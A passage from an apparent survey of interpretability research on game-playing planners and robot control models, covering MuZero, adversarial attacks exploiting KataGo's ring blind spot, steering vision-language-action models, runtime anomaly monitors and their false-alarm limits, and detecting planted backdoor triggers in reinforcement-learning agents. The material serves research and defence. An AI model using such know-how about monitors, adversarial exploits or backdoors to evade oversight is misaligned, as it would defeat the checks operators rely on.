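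In the board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for the first few predicted moves but were blurry after 20. The Atari predictions were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not recover the ball even from the current screen, before the model had predicted anything. That may be a failure of the decoder, the hidden state or both.

The researchers also decoded part of a search tree from Gomoku. Legal positions were clear, while impossible ones, such as those with a stone placed on an occupied point, were blurred. Some branches continued after the game was over. In one, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the game ended, so the hidden states seem to retain the result.

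The decoder lets people see the options the search considers, but training pushed the hidden states to be decodable, so an ordinary MuZero's states may be harder to read. Playing strength changed little overall, although the Ms. Pac-Man score rose by about a fifth. The decoded boards are also evidence only for the lowest rung of the ladder, because the researchers did not edit a decoded stone to see whether the search then chose another move.

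How can a search succeed with a model that drifts away from the game? Guei and colleagues point to averaging. If every value is the true value μ plus an error δ, then a move's average after n simulations is

Q = μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

and errors in opposite directions cancel. In Go, the average over 15 or 30 predicted steps was much closer to the right value than a single prediction was. In Pong, the errors lay mostly in one direction, and averaging did not reduce them, but they were too small to matter. The agents for Go and Gomoku got stronger with more simulations, while those for Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man got weaker after some thousands, probably because errors built up. The argument depends on errors that point in different directions. If the network overvalues every position in a branch, further search in that branch will not correct it.

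### Where the planning ends up

Search can influence an agent both during training and when it acts. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses by testing versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go and the control of simulated bodies. They scored each version on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the complete system.

| Where the agent used a deep search | Median score |
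|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions in training | 66.7% |
| To compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search was therefore already in the network's weights by the end of training. Searching after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed pendulum upright. Even in Go and Sokoban, agents that looked only two steps ahead during training did reasonably well.

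The search tree recorded when an agent chooses an action may explain little about why it chose that action. If searches during training gave the agent a habit, the habit is now in its prior, and a record of the current search will show only that the agent favored the action from the start.

DreamerV3 also learns a world model, but its trained policy does not build a tree of options when it acts. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the model predicts future hidden states, and the policy learns from these imagined sequences instead of from the screen. Decoders turn the hidden states into pictures, rewards and the chance that the episode continues, so people can see what the model predicts.

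Early results from editing such a model are discouraging. *RolloutFaith* (2026) tested eleven ways to edit DreamerV3's hidden states. In the survival game Crafter, the average gains were about 0.3 percentage points or less, and all but one of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. By comparison, edits to the Sokoban agent's path channels changed its move most of the time. An edit can fail because it changes the wrong direction in the activations, so these results do not show that the policy does not use the information.

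Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) argue in *world2vec* that a world model can support good control without being faithful to its environment, and that an unfaithful model is less useful to interpret. Their model learns from observations and actions without reward. They report that it follows the true system over long periods with less than a tenth of DreamerV3's parameters. A faithful model would make an agent's predictions easier to check, but the agent's values would still need a separate explanation.

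### A blind spot that search did not correct

KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any human player. In Go, players take turns to place stones, and a connected group of stones is captured when no empty points remain next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then to surround and capture the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer save it. Amateurs can beat the attacking program because it otherwise plays Go badly.

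| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Search helped, but it was far too slow to be a practical defence, because searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often did not fall until one move before the capture.

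The contrast with Leela's forgotten puzzles explains much of this. Leela's value estimate usually rose as soon as the winning move was on the board, so searching one move further was enough to find the mistake. KataGo's value estimate was still wrong many moves later, so the same error appeared throughout the branch and averaging could not remove it. The policy output also misjudged these positions, so it did little to direct the search to the right place. Since the parts of the system agreed, measuring disagreement between them would not have revealed the error.

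This was a failure of competence. Nothing suggests that KataGo was pursuing a goal other than winning.

To find the cause of the mistake, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations for a position with a ring and for the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. A later version of KataGo, trained on such positions, differed from the original in much the same channels. This narrows down where to look, but nobody has patched these channels to test whether they cause the mistake.

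KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed a mechanism in the discussion of a post titled *there are probably no superhuman go ais strong human players*. Because a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, it could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This works for a chain with ends, but in a ring the total can return to its starting point and include the same liberties again, so a group with 10 might seem to have 20. Wu observed that the error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. He also estimated that large vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games, too few for training to favour a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident in the general idea, but nobody had confirmed it inside the network.

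Later work shows that convolution cannot be the whole cause. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, in which information can travel across the board in one layer, to play Go at professional strength. It had the same weakness. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, the original attack worked when the program searched little, and a retrained attack worked when it searched a lot. Double counting is still a possible explanation, because a transformer could also learn to count badly. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about rings.

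Training on examples of the attack also gave limited protection. After KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the original attacker almost never won. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games against it when it searched 512 positions per move. Both of these attackers used rings, in slightly different shapes. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit.

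### What a record of the search contains

A planner's record lists the moves it considered, how often it returned to each, the replies it predicted and the values it assigned. This can expose a wrong goal before the agent acts. If the grid agent had a planner and a researcher moved the coin, the record would show high values for routes to the empty corner. It would not explain why the network assigned those values. The network might respond to the meeting of two walls or to the distance from the start, and the two features would lead the agent to different places in a new grid. To find out which one matters, researchers would have to probe and patch the value network, as they would in an agent without a planner.

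The search record is also hard to check using only its own contents. KataGo's record would have shown a winning chance above 99% and continuations in which the ring of stones survived, all consistent with one another. Someone can detect the mistake only by comparing those values with an independent source, such as the outcome of the game or a player who knows that the ring is in danger.

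## Robot control models

Vision-language-action models have no search tree to inspect, but most are built around a language model, so many tools developed for language models also work on them. Researchers have tested these tools least on the part of the network that produces the robot's movements.

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

The core of the robot control model is a vision-language model, a transformer already trained on large amounts of images and text. An encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns each one into a list of activations. The model also has a list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the instruction. The transformer processes all the lists together, so the activations for "basket" can include information from the patches that show the basket.

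OpenVLA's designers reassigned some rarely used tokens to movements, so the network outputs an action much as a language model outputs a word. π0.5 instead has an action expert, a smaller transformer that takes information from the core at every layer and produces 50 actions at a time. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.

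The expert generates these numbers by flow matching. It starts with random noise and adjusts it in ten steps, predicting the velocity (direction and speed) of the change at each step. Suppose one number should be 0.5 and starts at 2.0. If the expert predicts a velocity of −1.5 at every step, each step changes the number by a tenth of that, −0.15, and after ten steps it reaches 0.5.

### Finding "slow" in the weights

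Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for concepts in the core's feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum

FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

where the activations f depend on the input x, and the vectors w are fixed after training. Their method has three steps:

1. Pass each vector w through the model's final stage, which converts activations into tokens, and list the tokens it favours most. One vector in π0 favours "tough", "strength" and "strong".
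2. Group vectors whose tokens have similar meanings, either by hand or with a clustering algorithm.
3. While the robot works, set the activations f for one group, such as "slow" or "up", to a fixed value regardless of the input.

After training on robot actions, π0 kept most of the vocabulary of the vision-language model it came from. The researchers sampled ten vectors from each layer of both models and found recognisable patterns at similar rates. Their test was lenient, counting a pattern if 4 of a vector's top 30 tokens fitted it. Tokens for movements appeared in every layer and were most common in the last.

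They then steered OpenVLA through ten long tasks in simulation. With "fast" vectors active, the gripper moved 27.73% farther on average than with "slow" vectors, and up to 148.54% farther in some settings. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the standardized effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the effect was negligible in at least one setting. Because both conditions were steered, the difference could come mainly from either the "fast" or the "slow" vectors. "Up" vectors from the later half of the network moved the gripper 0.086 units on average, compared with 0.007 for those from the earlier half.

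In an experiment on a real UR5 arm, researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, on demonstrations that varied in height or speed. The instructions did not mention the variation. The researchers then activated six vectors at a time. The "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors gave the smallest movements, and both worked better than adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference, perhaps because the model's usual movements were already high and fast. Six random vectors also had little effect.

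The speed result is limited because the researchers calculated what every version of the model would do at each moment but had the arm carry out only the unsteered action. This shows that steering changes the next movement, but not whether the arm would have finished the task more slowly or got stuck. They also chose the "slow" vectors by searching for "safe" as well as "slow", so the effect may not be due to slowness alone.

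### Replaying one task inside another

Changing a robot's speed reveals little about its goal. In demonstrations, an object usually lies in about the same place, so a model could learn to go to the object or to the place, just as the grid agent could learn to head for the coin or the corner. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried to distinguish between going to the object and going to the place in five vision-language-action models.

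They recorded a model's activations during one task, A, then inserted them while the model was looking at the scene for another task, B, with the instruction for B. At each step they compared the direction of the resulting action a with the actions for the two tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive Δ means the robot is following the inserted task. The main results exclude near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

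| Model | Follows inserted task, near-ties excluded | Near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The last column uses the gripper's velocity instead of the model's action for X-VLA and GR00T, so it is not fully comparable between models. The results still depend heavily on the choice of measure. Only π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions, followed the inserted task in a large majority of cases by both measures.

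Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 has motor programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. They repeated the experiment on a UR10e arm, with the object from task A moved by 10–15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever other block was there.

This evidence is much weaker than it looks from the numbers. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, and the researchers overwrote the last two with recorded activations. Only the conversion into movements comes after those layers, so the recording determines the movement regardless of the camera image. The paper confirms that the replayed action matches the recorded one exactly if the starting noise is also the same. Even a robot that normally tracked objects perfectly would go to the old position if its final layers were replayed. Without the inserted activations, the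 same policy did reach for the displaced object.

A test with partial replacement has a similar problem. The researchers mixed the live and recorded activations in both layers, with a share α from the recording. At α = 0.25, 4 of 35 episodes followed the recorded task, and at α = 0.5, 34 of 35 did. The recording seems to have more influence than the live activations when the two are mixed equally, but the mixing happens twice. If the layers mostly pass on what they receive, the recording's final share is 1 − (1 − α)², or about 44% at α = 0.25 and 75% at α = 0.5. The switch to the recorded task would then happen about where simple averaging predicts.

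π0.5's ordinary behaviour gives better evidence that its movements are tied to particular coordinates. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which changing the objects' positions lowered the model's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one long task, it failed on 25 consecutive arrangements of the objects but succeeded on 23 and 20 in the neighbouring groups of 25. These failures suggest that the model has an unintended tendency to reach for familiar places, but they do not show where in the network it arises.

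### When the instruction and the scene disagree

A robot can often infer its task from the objects in front of it. To measure how much it relies on the instruction, Grant and colleagues left the instruction blank. The table compares scenes that allow several goals with scenes where the task is easier to infer.

| Model | Several possible goals: instruction → blank | Easier to guess: instruction → blank |
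|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% → 12.0% | 100.0% → 96.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.0% → 10.0% | 100.0% → 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0% → 0.0% | 93.0% → 70.0% |

All four models needed the instruction much more when the scene was ambiguous. With a blank instruction, SmolVLA failed every time on the easier scenes, but a version trained on another benchmark lost only 3 percentage points on that benchmark's easy tasks.

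The models also followed the wording of instructions poorly. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 trials. Changing the object's name while keeping the scene fixed had no statistically significant effect on where its gripper ended up.

This could be a submodule conflict in which vision overrides language, or the instruction could have little influence. Comparing a wrong instruction with a blank one helps to separate these explanations. If the instruction steered the robot towards the named object, naming the wrong object should lower success below the level for a blank instruction. In the easier scenes, X-VLA succeeded 60–90% of the time with the wrong name and 60% with none, so the wrong name did not visibly steer it. GR00T succeeded 50% of the time with the wrong name and 70% with none, which is some sign of conflict, though the researchers ran only 180 episodes per set of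 tasks across all the altered instructions.

### Is the fault in seeing or in moving?

Grant and colleagues trained probes on the late layers of all five models. The probes classified the kind of instruction the model had received with over 99% accuracy, even when the instruction barely affected behaviour. The researchers use this result to dispute another group's claim that π0.5 fails when objects move because its visual encoder changed during fine-tuning. They argue that the model's grounding, its link between words and scene, is intact, and that the fault must lie later, in the action pathway.

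The probe results show that the network encodes the instruction or task, but not that it encodes where the objects are. A model could represent "put the soup in the basket" perfectly and still represent the basket's position wrongly. To locate the fault, researchers could move objects to unfamiliar places and test whether probes can still read their true positions. If the core encodes the right position but the action expert reaches for the old one, the fault lies in the action pathway.

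There is stronger evidence that the core selects the goal. When researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, π0.5's success fell to 12 of 150 episodes. They then took a single direction, calculated from the difference between the real instruction and the filler, and added it to the activations in an early layer of the core. Success rose to 113 of 150, compared with 139 for the real instruction and 6 for a random direction of the same size. Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate pathway for actions.

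Activations inserted into the action expert tend to send the robot to the wrong place, while activations inserted into the core tend to make it stall. In SmolVLA, the robot followed the task the inserted activations came from in 78.6% of cases when the researchers changed the expert and 25.6% when they changed the core. The two parts therefore do different work, but this does not mean that they favour different actions in normal use, because the researchers created the conflict in these trials by combining activations from two tasks.

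The edits that restored a goal also had no competing instruction to overcome, because they replaced a missing one. A better test of conflict would keep a written instruction for one object, insert the direction for another, and measure how each affects the choice. In Leela, the look-ahead route still added measurable support for the winning move when the network chose a different move. Nobody has yet shown that an instruction a robot ignores similarly adds support for the instructed action.

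### What sparse autoencoders add

Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on the five models. In π0.5, single features could perfectly distinguish tasks that involve putting something down or opening something from other tasks. But removing features chosen for their link to such concepts left the success rate unchanged at 93% in one set of tasks, while removing features correlated with movements lowered it by 14 percentage points. So a feature can identify a task without being needed to perform it. Across models, removing one feature had no effect in 28–92% of cases, probably because several features carry the same information.

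The success rate also depends on how the autoencoder handles time. One version reconstructed the activations for each of π0.5's 50 actions separately, and the average success rate fell only from 89.9% to 81.3%. Another version averaged the activations over all 50 actions first, and the rate fell to 3.3%. The average captured over 95% of the variance but lost the difference between approaching an object, gripping it and letting go. X-VLA, however, did better with the averaged version.

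Other groups have used such features to control robots. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) steered π0.5's choice of object on a real robot arm while the instruction was empty. As with the restored goals, the steering did not have to override a written instruction.

### Choosing which attention heads to retrain

Interpretability can also guide training. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, used it to adapt π0 and π0.5 to a Franka arm with 20 demonstrations per task. For each of the core's 144 attention heads, they did the following:

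1. Take one moment in a demonstration and find the moments in other demonstrations where the head's activations were most similar.
2. Average the actions at those moments and use the result to predict the action at the original one.
3. Repeat for the other moments, and give the head a score equal to its mean squared error.

They selected the 20 attention heads with the lowest errors, then retrained the parts that determine what those heads attend to, along with the feed-forward parts of the same layers. They kept the action expert frozen.

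The new method beat a standard method that adapts all the heads in nine of ten comparisons. The largest gain was on pressing a button with π0, where success rose from 45% to 75%. The exception was the same task with π0.5, where the standard method led by 90% to 85%. This contradicts the statement in the paper's text that the new method matched or beat the standard one every time. Each result comes from 40 trials, so several of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The new method trained 96% fewer parameters and took about a fifth less time with π0.

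It is less clear that the selected heads caused the improvement. Retraining only the heads gave a success rate of 10% on one task, compared with 80% when the feed-forward parts, which serve the whole layer, were also retrained. Selecting heads by how much performance dropped when noise disrupted them gave only 15%, so the heads that matter most to a model's current behaviour may not be the best ones to retrain. The scores measure whether similar activations go with similar actions, so they are evidence only for the lowest rung of the ladder.

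### Steering models that predict video

World action models predict what the camera will see next as well as what the robot should do. They still fail when someone moves the camera, changes the gripper's starting position or adds noise to the image, although their predictions might be expected to make them robust. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the activations that these disturbances shift.

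The researchers ran three models on normal and disturbed inputs and computed the differences in activations. They reduced these differences to three dimensions and tested whether a plane could separate normal from disturbed activations. A plane often separated them in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but rarely in LingBot-VA. The researchers expected steering to work only where the separation was clear.

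Ordinary steering adds the average difference with the same strength every time, however disturbed the activations are, so it can push too far. The researchers therefore adapted the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering. In simplified form, it chooses a push u at each layer to minimize

Σ (q e² + r u²)

where e is the distance from the normal activations along the chosen direction, and q and r set the relative cost of errors and pushes. To predict how a push will carry through to later layers, the method treats each layer as approximately linear. The resulting push is proportional to e. If a distance of 2 calls for a push of 1, a distance of 1 calls for a push of 0.5, and activations already at the target need none.

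| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed push | Regulated push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera moved | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper moved | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera moved | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
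| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The regulated push usually worked better, but the fixed push produced the largest average gain, about 41 percentage points. The changes for LingBot-VA with regulation were within the margin of error, as the researchers had predicted. That prediction is useful evidence on the fourth rung of the ladder, because it used a measurement made without steering to indicate where steering would work.

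The steering method has a narrow use so far. All the results come from simulation, and the researchers tested Cosmos-Policy only on groups of tasks that their analysis had shown share a representation. They have no way to tell in advance which tasks will share one. An operator would also need to know which disturbance had occurred, since each steering direction comes from examples of one kind of disturbance. The steering corrects the effects of a bad view or starting position, so it provides no evidence about the robot's goals.

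### Controllers without a language core

World action models generate their output by diffusion, which gradually removes noise. Smaller diffusion policies generate only actions this way and may have no language component. Researchers can patch their activations at a chosen layer and noise-removal step.

Grant and colleagues included one model without language, ACT, which controls two arms from camera images. Inserting activations from another task left ACT's output exactly the same, so the intervention evidently did not reach the computation that determines the output, and the 0% rate at which ACT followed the inserted task is uninformative. Hiding the part of the image where most of the work takes place had more effect, lowering success from 100% to 10% on one task and from 78% to 20% on another. These drops confirm that ACT needs to see the workspace but do not show how it uses what it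 sees.

Walking controllers differ even more from language models. Engineers usually train them by reinforcement learning in simulation, with joint angles, speeds and body tilt as inputs and a target for each joint as the output. Researchers cannot apply the method of Häon and colleagues, because there are no tokens onto which to project the weights, but they can still use probes and patching. For example, the simulator records how slippery the ground is, so a researcher could train a probe to read slipperiness, copy the relevant activations from a run on ice into a run on concrete, and see whether the robot shortens its steps.

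### Experiments on a moving body

The effect of a patch is harder to measure in a robot than in a game, where researchers can count how often the move changes. A robot's movements vary continuously, and two tasks often begin with almost the same reach. In X-VLA, 60% of the steps were near-ties between the inserted task and the instructed one. Even when Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps for π0.5, 70–87% of episodes counted as following the inserted task. This measure evidently detects a general resemblance in direction, so it is a poor test of whether the robot is carrying out a plan.

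Effects can also appear long after their cause. A model that outputs 50 actions at once may carry out many of them before it processes another image, so an error in one pass can affect a long stretch of movement. In GR00T, removing features only in the early part of an episode lowered success by 29.7 percentage points, almost as much as removing them throughout (30.5 points). Removing them in the middle or at the end lowered success by about 14 points.

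Interventions on hardware also carry physical risk. When Grant and colleagues inserted random activations of the same size as the recorded ones, the UR10e moved incoherently. Such controls are necessary, but the movements they produce are the hardest to predict. Executing only the unsteered action, as Häon and colleagues did in their speed test, avoids this risk, but researchers then cannot observe the consequences of steering.

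Simulation is safer but can hide errors. In the flow-matching example, suppose a researcher replays the speed of −1.5 but the noise starts at 3.0 instead of 2.0. The number ends at 1.5 instead of 0.5, because the replayed speed was right only for a start of 2.0. The π0.5 experiments had the same mismatch. In two simulated checks, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, both larger than the action itself, which had a size of 1.03. The simulated results still looked almost perfect because the measure compared only directions over a whole episode. On the real arm, the replay was weak and the gripper commands were too large until the researchers also replayed the original noise.

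## Detecting abnormal internal states during operation

A monitor that only reads a robot's activations can run for as long as the robot does, because reading activations is safe. Overwriting them while the robot is working can be dangerous.

### How a monitor scores a state

Such a monitor is a form of anomaly detection: it scores each new state by its distance from a record of normal operation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually summarize the record by the average of each activation (μ) and a covariance matrix (Σ), a table of how much the activations vary and how closely each pair varies together. A common score for a new set of activations h is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

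d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose the layer has only two units, with activations x and y. In normal operation, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes

d² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

When the activations x and y are both 2, d² is 4.4. When x is 2 and y is −2, d² is 40. In both states, each unit is two standard deviations from its average, so a monitor that checked the units separately would treat the states alike. But if the activations follow a normal distribution, about 11% of ordinary states have a d² of 4.4 or more, while only about 2 in a billion have a d² of 40 or more. The second state is abnormal because the two activations deviate from their averages in opposite directions.

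Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, apply this distance to the last layer of activations in π0.5 and X-VLA. Both models generate movements from random noise, so their activations would differ between runs even with the same camera image. The researchers therefore use the same noise every time they compute the score. Each pass plans a series of actions, and they compute a distance for each action and keep the largest. They use the robot's fine-tuning data as their record of normal operation.

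### Why false alarms add up

A robot that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of normal states, it produces 36 false alarms an hour. Successive states are similar, so these alarms would probably come in bursts, but each burst could still stop the robot. If the robot has a real fault once in 100 hours, there will be about 3,600 false alarms for every real fault. To get no more than one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, engineers would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 288,000.

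Many researchers therefore set the threshold for whole episodes, using conformal prediction. In a simple version, they run 99 successful episodes, record the highest score in each, and use the 95th lowest of these 99 values as the threshold. A new successful episode then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, whatever the distribution of the scores. If each episode lasts a minute, that still allows an average of up to three false alarms an hour. The guarantee also requires new episodes to come from the same conditions as the 99, so it may not hold when conditions change, which is when a monitor is most useful.

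### Four kinds of abnormality

People want monitors to detect at least four different things, which the grid agent can illustrate:

- An unfamiliar input. The grid contains a kind of wall that the agent has never seen, though it may still reach the coin.
- An imminent failure. The agent is about to get stuck, perhaps in a grid that looks quite ordinary.
- A planted trigger. Someone has tampered with training so that the agent avoids the coin whenever the walls form a particular pattern.
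- Normal behaviour for an abnormal reason. The agent walks to the coin as usual, but something other than the coin caused it to.

A distance score most directly measures how unfamiliar a state is. Seligmann and colleagues note that an unfamiliar state need not lead to failure, and that a robot can fail without anything looking unusual. They therefore add a second detector, which compares successive plans. If the model plans 50 actions, carries out 25 and then plans again, the old and new plans overlap for 25 actions. Persistent disagreement over the overlapping actions is a sign of trouble. The combined system raises an alarm when either detector does.

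They tested both detectors on real robots and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With π0.5 on a task with blocks, comparing plans scored 0.95 and the distance score reached 0.73. With X-VLA on a task with a drawer, the distance score did better, reaching 0.90 against 0.83 for comparing plans. Combining the two scored 0.81 on the blocks task and 0.91 on the drawer task, so it protects against choosing the wrong detector but is not always best.

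### Predicting robot failures

Examples of failure are hard to collect, and nobody can list every kind in advance. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025) trained detectors only on successful runs. Their best detector is a network that learns to turn ordinary observations into random noise with a known distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce values too large for that distribution, so the detector uses the sum of their squares as its anomaly score. Its inputs are the robot's state and the output of its image encoder, so it covers only an early stage of the robot's network.

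The detectors were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures they caught and the share of successful runs they didn't flag. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Choosing one detector beforehand would probably give somewhat worse results. Alarms often coincided with a visible mistake, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

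Most of the detectors did worse when the researchers changed the scene, for instance by crumpling the towel or using a green one, but kept the thresholds set under the original conditions. Some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues say that many of these runs were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. Setting the threshold in the new scene helped, but that requires successful runs there first.

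The detector in *SAFE* (2025), a small network that takes a robot model's last-layer activations and outputs a failure score, learns from failures too. In one model, π0-FAST, the activations from failing runs of different simulated tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that a single detector could work for many tasks. To test this, the researchers left some tasks out of the detector's training.

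The table compares their detector with a baseline that scores each state by its Mahalanobis distance from successful runs minus its distance from failed ones. Each figure is roughly the chance, in percent, that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Robot model | *SAFE*, familiar tasks | *SAFE*, new tasks | Mahalanobis, familiar tasks | Mahalanobis, new tasks |
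|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 73 | 73 | 62 | 59 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 90 | 80 | 94 | 84 |
| π0, simulated | 74 | 73 | 77 | 74 |
| Reproduction of π0, simulated | 90 | 85 | 88 | 53 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 87 | 64 | 76 | 54 |

The simple distance did slightly better in two of the simulated settings, but on the real robot's new tasks it was close to guessing. The trained detector scored only 64 there, though this was the best result of any method tested. In those experiments, the activations from successful and failed runs did not separate clearly. The researchers suggest that failures in more varied tasks have less in common.

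In one simulator, an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed episodes run to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would have looked perfect, so the researchers compared all runs of a task at the same time step.

To measure how much warning the detector gave, people watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in. The detector often raised its alarm earlier. For π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. An alarm that early probably reflects a difficult task or starting position rather than a mistake the robot is making. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five settings.

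Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) address both timing and false alarms in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They argue that a detector trained on a whole failed run mostly learns what a robot looks like after it has failed, so they trained theirs only on the part before the failure, which people marked in each recording. On new tasks, this improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the strongest trained alternative.

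They also choose the threshold h to meet two targets at once:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

Here α and β are the rates an engineer asks for, and δ is the accepted chance that the threshold misses a target. Without the second target, a detector that never raised an alarm would qualify. On familiar tasks, both targets held every time the procedure certified a threshold, compared with 57–71% of the time for other detectors. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% for the others, but this means it still failed in at least 14% of certified runs.

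The detector also classifies each predicted failure as one of ten types, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. This helps in choosing a correction, and the researchers report that combining alarms with steering raised success rates on real robots. However, the "failed grasp" label would cover both a robot that reaches for the wrong place because it misjudges distance and one that reaches there out of habit.

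### Planted triggers

Someone who controls an agent's training can plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen cue called the trigger. An agent with a backdoor is useful for testing monitors because researchers know exactly which unwanted behaviour it contains.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, studied backdoor triggers that blend in with the agent's ordinary surroundings. Using the Atari game Breakout, they first tested an existing defence that filters each picture before the agent receives it, removing whatever does not fit a record of normal pictures. The filter worked on an obvious trigger but not on one that resembled a normal part of the game.

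The researchers then looked for the trigger in the activations of a different agent, which crosses a small grid while avoiding lava. They trained one normal agent and one with a backdoor that made it walk into lava when the lava squares formed a rare pattern. Without the trigger, each agent succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes, so ordinary testing would not have distinguished them. In the agent with the backdoor, many of the policy network's 256 units had significantly different activations when the trigger was in view than when the goal was in view.

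Their detector is simpler than one based on the Mahalanobis distance. They recorded 64 units over 10,000 episodes without the trigger and found the range containing the middle 96% of each unit's activations. The detector flags an episode if too many activations fall outside these ranges. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others.

These figures are probably optimistic because they come from the best of nine ranges, each tried with 80 thresholds, and a user who had never seen the trigger could not have known which combination to choose. Real triggers would also be rare. If the trigger appeared in 1 episode out of 1,000, then 100,000 episodes would produce 92 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones.

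It is also unclear whether the detector responds to the backdoor or only to an unfamiliar scene, because the rare pattern of lava might put any network in an unusual state. Showing the same pattern to the normal agent would help to settle this. If that agent's activations stayed within their usual ranges, the alarm would be evidence of the backdoor.

A different approach is to search for the trigger before anyone uses the agent. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, did this for two-player games between simulated bodies, in which the trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent. They do not need the agent's weights or activations, only the ability to play against it and see its rewards. The search works as follows:

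1. Train an opponent to make the agent lose reward.
2. Let the opponent move for a short time, 10 or 40 steps depending on the game.
3. Make the opponent stop, and watch the agent for another 50 steps.
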